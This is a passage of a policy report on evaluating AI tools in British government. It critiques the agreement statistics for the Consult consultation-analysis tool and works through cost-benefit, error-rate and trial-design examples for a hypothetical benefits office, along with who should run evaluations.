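To compare Consult with a human reviewer, the Incubator calculates an F1 score for each answer and then takes the average:

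F1 = 2 × themes in common ÷ (Consult's themes + reviewer's themes)

If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues' *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes the first live test, which used a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a larger consultation on British disability benefits.

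| | Scottish consultation | Benefits consultation |
|---|---|---|
| F1, Consult and one reviewer | 0.76 | 0.816 |
| F1, two reviewers | 0.81 (from an earlier test) | 0.710 |
| Answers where the reviewer changed nothing | 60% | 73% |
| Answers where two reviewers chose identical themes | 62% (from an earlier test) | 65% |

The Incubator concluded from the benefits consultation that Consult's choices of themes matched people's choices more closely than people's choices matched each other's. That may be true, but the comparison favours Consult. Reviewers saw its themes already ticked, so anyone who saved an answer without reading it would have recorded perfect agreement. The two F1 scores also come from separate rounds of checking, and policy staff gave further feedback on the themes between rounds. Clearer themes would probably have raised the agreement between two people as well.

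Consult's agreement with human reviewers on answers from a campaign website rose sharply between two rounds. In the first round, two reviewers scored about 0.48 for agreement with each other, and Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them. In the second round, Consult scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. The campaign questions were the same, so the increase probably came from better themes or a change in how people reviewed. To find out how good Consult is, the Incubator could have two people code the same answers without seeing its suggestions.

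Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to Think Digital Partners (2025). In the benefits consultation, the median check took 19 seconds. At that speed, the experts could check about 4,200 answers in 22 hours, so they probably checked fewer than one in ten. Checking all 50,000 would have taken about 260 hours. Most of the saving therefore depends on trusting answers that nobody checked. The Scottish reviewers wanted to start checking only a share of the answers, but said they needed more confidence in the tool first.

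*Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* estimates that the government spends £20 million a year analysing consultation responses. Even eliminating that cost would save only a tiny fraction of the £36 billion a year that ministers expect to save by simplifying and automating work. Faster results and a better understanding of what people wrote may matter more than the savings. Departments were still on a waiting list in July 2026, with a full rollout planned for 2027 (*Consult* (2026)).

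### What agreement leaves out

The evaluators argue that policymakers care more about the ranking of themes than the exact counts, and that Consult's errors hardly affect the ranking. On one Scottish question, though, Consult ranked theme A first, with 318 answers to theme B's 277, while the reviewers ranked B first, with 329 to A's 250. The evaluators treat this as a small difference because each theme moved only one place, but a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer from Consult than from the reviewers.

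A ranking also can't show which arguments are good. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a draft rule, and one of them, a nurse, points out that the rule would make an emergency treatment illegal. That comment should change the rule, however many people mention the cost. If Consult missed it, the average F1 score would fall by at most 0.0001. Such an omission would not have shown up in the comparison of rankings in the benefits consultation either, because the Incubator left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers.

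Reviewers of the benefits consultation marked over 3,000 answers (4.5%) as containing a point that was not on the list of themes. The Incubator reasonably took this as a sign that no common theme was missing. But these answers are a likely place to find a rare and important argument, so someone should read them all. In a real consultation, nobody would know which answers they were without checking, because Consult had no option to mark them. It had that option in Scotland, but used it only 47 times, compared with 793 times by the reviewers.

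People miss rare arguments too. In an ordinary analysis, officials usually draw up the themes from a sample of answers, whereas Consult uses all of them. The Incubator could test both methods by writing 30 realistic answers, each with a serious objection that nobody else raised, and mixing them with real ones. It could then count how many of these objections reach the officials who decide the policy.

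Consult did about equally well on answers from disabled and non-disabled people, with F1 scores of 0.819 and 0.815. Computer Weekly reports that an evaluation of a similar tool at the Department for Transport warns that language models may do worse on answers in poor English or slang. Testers could check this by submitting the same opinion written in different styles.

### Better measures of a law

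An office that drafts laws or regulations with AI could track these measures, and compare them with similar texts that it drafted without AI:

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found before enactment | Two lawyers check the draft separately | More errors found may mean better checking |
| Errors found after enactment | Officials who apply the law report problems | A new law may not have been used much yet |
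| Corrective amendments | Analysts count changes that repair a mistake, not changes of policy | A busy legislature may leave mistakes in place |
| Court losses | Lawyers follow challenges for several years | The people affected may not be able to afford a case |
| Compliance costs | Researchers time a sample of people and firms | Costs look low if people ignore the rule |
| Replies to consultees | Reviewers check whether the published response answers each serious point | A reply can mention a point without answering it |
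| Members' understanding | Staff ask members a few factual questions before the vote | Party briefings may teach only the expected answers |

The two lawyers can also estimate how many errors they both missed. If the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are the same, the second found half of the errors that the first found. The second lawyer's 10 are then probably about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. This works only if the lawyers check independently. If both rely on the same AI tool, they will tend to miss the same errors and the estimate will be too low.

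Court losses and amendments take years to appear, so an office should start with measures it can collect before enactment. An agency that writes dozens of routine regulations a year could also choose at random which ones to draft with AI.

Members of a legislature often vote on long bills they haven't read, so an office should measure their understanding of ordinary bills too. AI might improve their understanding, for example by explaining how an amendment would change a particular person's benefits. It could also reduce their understanding if they receive more bills than they have time to study.

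### Clerical delay and deliberation

A US transport official said at a conference in January 2026 that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down. Slow lawmaking does cause harm, because people get hurt before safety rules are approved and firms keep paying to comply with rules that no longer serve a purpose.

But some of the time spent making a law improves it. Opponents find mistakes, affected people explain how a rule would work in practice, and legislators learn what they are voting for. People who lose the argument may also accept the result more readily if someone has listened to them. Virginia spent roughly two years on its current building code, held over 40 public meetings, and later cited the code as one of its greatest successes in cutting regulation. A quick draft couldn't have replaced those meetings, though the code may not have needed the full two years.

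The way to separate delay from deliberation is to record what happens at each step. Here is an invented regulation that takes 260 days:

| Step | Days now | Days with AI and another lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Researching and writing a draft | 40 | 20 |
| Waiting for a lawyer | 50 | 0 |
| Legal check | 5 | 5 |
| Public comment | 60 | 60 |
| Sorting the comments | 45 | 5 |
| Deciding what to change | 40 | 40 |
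| Formatting and publication | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 260 | 132 |

The process becomes about half as long, with no less time for public comment or decisions. The largest saving comes from hiring a lawyer, not from AI. To shorten the process by 70%, to 78 days, the government would have to cut another 54 days, mostly by giving the public less time to respond or officials less time to consider the responses.

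Rulemaking timetables also limit the benefit of faster writing. Under Virginia's 2026 order, the budget department and a cabinet secretary have a combined 122 days to review an ordinary regulation over its three stages. The agency has up to 180 days after each of two comment periods to submit the next stage. If a regulation took all 482 of these days, using AI to save 30 days of writing would shorten that time by about 6%.

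Some steps, such as reading comments, are partly clerical and partly deliberative. Counting how many people mentioned cost is clerical, but officials who read the comments also learn why people object. They may lose that understanding if they see only a dashboard. They could use some of the time they save to read a few hundred randomly chosen comments in full, along with every comment that fits no theme.

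The amount of deliberation should also depend on how much people disagree. Virginia has a fast-track process for rules that officials expect to be uncontroversial. Such a process would suit repealing rules for lottery games that no longer exist, but not deciding whether new houses need fire sprinklers.

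## Designing an assessment, with a worked example

An assessment has to start before the purchase, while the office can still record how the old process works and some staff still work without the tool.

Three British sources of guidance can help. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026) is the official manual for evaluating policies and programmes. Its latest revision added material on AI, but only for evaluators who use AI in their own work (UK government, *Summary of Magenta Book Updates*, 2026). To evaluate an AI system, officials need a supplement, *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*. The National Audit Office's May 2026 guide consists mostly of questions for audit committees, which oversee risk and spending inside public bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing, published the same month, is meant to help policymakers judge other people's claims. *Measuring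 up*, by Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute, describes the briefing's findings.

The three differ on method. In the supplement, the government tells evaluators to consider a randomised trial first, and other designs if a trial isn't feasible or appropriate. The National Audit Office's questions deal mainly with strategy, data, security and accountability, and none is about a control group. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants researchers to combine methods, for example by comparing the time savings staff report with observed work.

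The National Audit Office considers it "a major flaw" to judge experiments by the same value-for-money test as established technology, because experiments take longer to pay off and fail more often. The Ada Lovelace Institute, by contrast, wants stricter accounting, since many savings estimates leave out costs. Each position suits a different stage of a project. A department can reasonably spend £20,000 to find out whether an idea works without promising a return, but it needs the full calculation before it puts a saving into a budget.

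### Eight steps

1. State the claim and who gains. Nobody can test "AI will make us more efficient", but an office can test "caseworkers will decide a claim in 45 minutes instead of 60, with no more wrong decisions". It should also write down whether the gain will go to claimants, staff or the budget, because the same 15 minutes can't go to all three.

2. Record a baseline. This covers time, cost, errors and backlog, along with a description of how staff do the work now. If some already use free chatbots, the description should include that.

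3. Choose the counterfactual. The office should compare the system with the cheapest change that might solve the same problem, such as a simpler form, as well as with carrying on as before. To make the comparison fair, it can randomise who gets the system, when they get it or who receives encouragement to use it. A small office can randomise by day. If 12 officials work for 20 days, and the office draws lots each morning to choose six who will use AI, it gets 120 working days with the system and 120 without. The drawback is that switching back and forth may confuse staff.

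4. Fix the quality measures and the largest acceptable loss in advance. The National Audit Office warns that pilots can drift into live use without proper controls. A written rule, such as a number of wrongful refusals at which the pilot stops, makes this less likely.

5. List lifetime and accountability costs. According to Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that many estimates neglect the lifetime cost of the technology and what else the money could have bought. Staff can find missing items with a "pre-mortem", a meeting in which they assume the system has failed and suggest reasons.

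6. Decide how to use the freed time. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that transcription tools could give them more time for their relationships with the people they help, but some managers implied that they might raise caseloads instead. Higher caseloads could also count as a productivity gain, unless stress drives people out of the profession. The office should choose a use before the system arrives and make a named manager responsible for it.

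7. Publish a range. It should include the unfavourable results, even if the lowest figure is a loss.

8. Measure again after a year. Researchers rarely follow up pilots, Parker notes, so little is known about longer-term effects. The office should compare the results with its original forecast, because an error that recurs across several projects tells analysts how to correct the next forecast. It should also check whether neighbouring teams have more work than before.

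Choosing a good quality measure is difficult, and an example in the government's supplement gets it wrong. In an invented trial, grant officers with an AI fraud detector refuse 10% of about 20,000 applications, while officers without it refuse 5% of another 20,000. Applicants overturn the same share of refusals on appeal in both groups. The supplement treats this as evidence that the additional refusals didn't harm legitimate applicants.

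Two groups of officers can have the same share of refusals overturned on appeal even if one group wrongly refuses more applicants. Suppose each group decides the same number of applications, and the officers with AI refuse 2,000 while those without it refuse 1,000. If appeals overturn 4% of refusals in each group, the officers with AI have made 80 known mistakes and the others 40. An office should therefore count wrongful refusals as a share of all applications, not of refusals, and it can't rely on appeals alone to find them.

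### An office with 100,000 claims

Consider another invented benefits office, which decides 100,000 claims a year. Each claim takes 60 minutes of staff time at £30 an hour, and AI cuts this to 45 minutes. The saving is £7.50 a claim. In the net-gain formula, the year looks like this:

| | Term | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gross saving | N × (c0 − c1) | £750,000 |
| AI system | I | −£200,000 |
| Correcting added errors | Q | −£75,000 |
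| Reviewing a sample of decisions | A | −£75,000 |
| Records and audit | A | −£100,000 |
| Net gain if the office uses all the freed time | | £300,000 |

If the office uses only 40% of the freed time, the £750,000 shrinks to £300,000. The costs are still £450,000, so the office loses £150,000 a year.

AI frees 25,000 hours of caseworkers' time a year. The £450,000 cost would otherwise pay for 15,000 hours, so to break even the office has to use at least 15,000 of the freed hours, or 60%. It could decide 20,000 more claims from a backlog at 45 minutes each, or leave nine or ten posts vacant. If it has no backlog and doesn't intend to reduce its staff, it should find another use for the time before it signs a contract.

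Now suppose that a simpler form, without AI, would cut the time per claim to 54 minutes and cost £40,000 a year to design and maintain.

| | Gross saving | Costs | Net gain if all freed time is used | Net gain if 40% is used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | £750,000 | £450,000 | £300,000 | −£150,000 |
| Simpler form | £300,000 | £40,000 | £260,000 | £80,000 |

The AI system saves more than twice as much time as the form, but it is the better option only if the office uses more than 91% of the time each option frees. The form is the safer choice for most offices.

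The office could also introduce the new form and use AI. If AI still brings the time down to 45 minutes after the form has changed, it saves nine minutes instead of 15. Those nine minutes are worth £450,000 a year, exactly what the system costs, so AI adds no net benefit even if the office uses every freed minute. If AI instead takes a quarter off whatever time remains, it saves 13.5 minutes, for a net benefit of at most £225,000 a year. The office could find out which estimate is closer by starting the trial after it introduces the new form. If the trial started earlier, the time saved with AI would include minutes that the form could have saved.

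The office doesn't know any of these inputs exactly. Suppose that in ordinary work AI saves between 12 and 18 minutes a claim, and managers expect to use between 40% and 80% of the time:

| Minutes saved per claim | Share of freed time used | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | −£210,000 |
| 15 | 60% | £0 |
| 18 | 80% | £270,000 |

An honest announcement would give the range from a loss of £210,000 to a gain of £270,000. A press office would probably prefer £750,000.

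### Errors that claimants bear

The £75,000 for correcting errors covers only the mistakes the office finds. Suppose AI causes 1,500 more wrongful refusals a year, and the office corrects 1,000 of them at £75 each. The people wrongly refused in the other 500 cases each miss out on £1,000 they are legally entitled to. Their combined loss of £500,000 turns the best result, a gain of £300,000, into a loss of £200,000. If the office uses only 40% of the freed time, the loss is £650,000.

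An office shouldn't count the £500,000 as a gain, because the government has no right to that money, even though the country as a whole is no poorer when the government keeps it. The harm may also exceed £1,000 for someone who falls behind on the rent while waiting.

This calculation sets an upper bound on the loss the office should accept. At £1,000 each, 300 uncorrected refusals, or only three in every thousand claims, would cancel the £300,000 gain.

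The office may not be able to detect such a small increase. Its £75,000 review budget pays for 2,500 second decisions at an hour each. If 2% of all claims end in a wrongful refusal, a random sample of 2,500 claims estimates the yearly number to within about 550, which is too imprecise for a limit of 300. If the office refuses 20,000 claims a year and draws the whole sample from those refusals, the margin falls to about 235, but the office learns nothing about wrongful approvals. Comparing the result with a baseline sample adds uncertainty.

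The office should therefore publish this margin with its results. The margin matters less if officials themselves decide every case that might be refused, though this would use up some of the time saved.

### How much evaluation a small tool needs

All this would be too much for a small purchase. If 20 press officers want an AI assistant that costs £200 a year each, a few weeks of an analyst's time would cost more than the £4,000 of licences. The team could instead write down what it expects, time a few typical tasks before and after getting the assistant, and check the usage records before renewing.

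The *Magenta Book* reserves substantial evaluations for projects that are high-profile, uncertain or risky, expensive, or likely to teach something useful. For a pilot, officials should consider the cost of the full roll-out. Twenty licences are a small expense if only the press office will use them, but the full roll-out is a large one if the department plans to buy 20,000 licences for £4 million a year.

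Price is also a poor guide to risk. A free chatbot that drafts refusal letters can do more harm than an expensive one that summarises meetings. Civil Service World's *Evaluation Task Force flags new guidance on AI tools* reports that, under the supplement, many AI projects need more thorough evaluation than ordinary projects of the same size, because they are untested and could do harm. The Department for Transport and the consultancy Frontier Economics helped write the supplement.

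Even a high-stakes system doesn't need every test at once. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* describes four levels of evaluation, starting with whether the model behaves as its makers intend. J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, advises funders not to demand impact evaluations too early. The same order makes sense in government, because there is no point in measuring how quickly caseworkers work with a tool if it misreads one form in ten.

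When the tool is ready, a trial can be cheap. The invented office decides about 2,000 claims a week. If it randomly assigns half of them to AI for four weeks, staff decide the other 4,000 without it, and the office gives up at most £30,000 in staff time that AI could have saved. It also has to pay someone to run the trial, but it may avoid a system that loses £150,000 every year.

### Models that change faster than trials

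AI suppliers replace their models so often that a two-year study may describe a product that is no longer sold. But an office with many similar cases doesn't need two years to measure the time saved. If the time per claim has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, four weeks are enough to estimate the average saving to within about 1.3 minutes. The office can repeat the trial when the supplier makes a major change.

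Each report should state the exact version of the model, the instructions it received and the dates of the trial. Otherwise, if the result is different a year later, nobody can tell whether the model, the staff or the claims changed.

Between trials, the office can run each new version on a few hundred past claims for which experts have agreed on the right decision. It should keep these claims from the supplier, who might otherwise adjust the product to do well on them. *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists a November 2026 report on a similar test, in which the group gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. Such a test takes hours or days but evaluates only the model, so the office still needs trials to learn whether staff notice the new version's mistakes.

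Slow outcomes, such as appeals, are harder to assess because they can take months, and the office may have changed models twice by then. A permanent control group of claims decided without AI helps, as long as the office records which model version handled each of the other claims.

Falling prices can also make an assessment out of date. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a system that is too expensive when it is assessed might be good value a year later.

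How much this matters depends on what the office is paying for. Suppose the £200,000 it spends on the system each year includes £60,000 for use of the model, £100,000 for software, training and support, and £40,000 for a fifth of the set-up cost. A 13-fold fall in the price of using the model would cut the £60,000 to about £5,000. The office would then break even by using 53% of the freed time instead of 60%. If it used 40%, it would still lose about £95,000 a year, because most of its costs are for people who review, correct and keep records, and their pay doesn't fall with the price of AI.

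The rate also varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold on another. The difference hardly matters for the invented office, because even a free model would save it no more than £60,000.

The office spread £200,000 of set-up costs over five years, or £40,000 a year. If it replaces the system after two years, that rises to £100,000 a year, which cancels the saving from the cheaper model. The office would do better to negotiate a contract that lets it change models without rebuilding everything else and that passes on price cuts, which the supplier may otherwise keep.

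More accurate models may matter more than cheaper ones. A model that made fewer mistakes would reduce the cost of correcting errors and the harm to claimants, and after several good trials the office could safely review fewer decisions. These possible gains are a good reason to repeat an assessment, but not to include them in this year's budget.

### Who should evaluate

The company selling a system wants a favourable result, and a minister who has announced a saving often does too. For almost two years, the British government told the public that AI could add £400 billion to the economy. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Government's £400 Billion AI Boost Figure Came From a Google-Commissioned Report* (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting, the figure came from work the consultancy Public First did for Google in 2023. Public First also produced the £38 billion public-sector forecast for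 Google Cloud.

In reply to a parliamentary question, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the government's own estimate of £55 billion to £140 billion by 2030, with a central figure of £120 billion, which he called "hugely uncertain". Bot Mutiny reports that ministers had known this lower estimate since at least November 2025, almost a year earlier. Google's funding doesn't prove that the £400 billion figure was wrong, and both numbers are forecasts for the whole economy rather than measured savings. But the government kept using Google's figure even though it had a lower estimate of its own.

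Parker writes that AI companies too often end up "mark(et)ing their own homework". Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings* describes the institute's related concern that it is circular for researchers to ask language models which tasks language models can do. For the same reason, an office shouldn't let a system grade its own decisions.

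An evaluation run inside government avoids the vendor's interest in the result, but ministers still have one. The AI Security Institute, which ran its study of workplace tasks alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit, has no product to sell, but it is part of a government that has promised large gains from AI. The team that introduces a system also has an interest, because its members want their project to continue. They usually track whether the expected benefits appear, which the *Magenta Book* calls "benefits management". This tracking doesn't show what caused the change, so it can't replace an evaluation.

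Departments often hire outside specialists to evaluate their programmes. That helps, but a consultancy that hopes for another contract may be reluctant to disappoint its client. Auditors are more independent. In *The NAO's AI Strategy*, the National Audit Office promises independent assurance over how the bodies it audits use AI. But it can't run a trial for every department, and by the time auditors arrive, there may be no baseline left to examine.

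It is probably best to divide the work. The contract requires the supplier to provide usage logs. The office records times and decisions. Someone with no stake in the project, such as a university team, assigns cases to the groups, chooses the sample for review and analyses the results. Caseworkers and claimants help choose what to measure, since they are most likely to know where a system causes trouble.

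Public commitments protect the evaluators. If they register their plan before collecting data, nobody can quietly replace the error rate with user satisfaction when the error rate turns out to be high. British departments already have to list evaluations on a public registry. The government's research rules require them to publish the final report within 12 weeks of agreeing it, without ministerial interference.

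However, the *Magenta Book* also lists "ministerial clearance" among the steps required for publication, which gives a minister a chance to delay bad news. It recommends getting ministers' offices to agree to the publication plan at the start, before anyone knows the results. A department could go further and announce the publication date in advance, so the public would notice if a report didn't appear.
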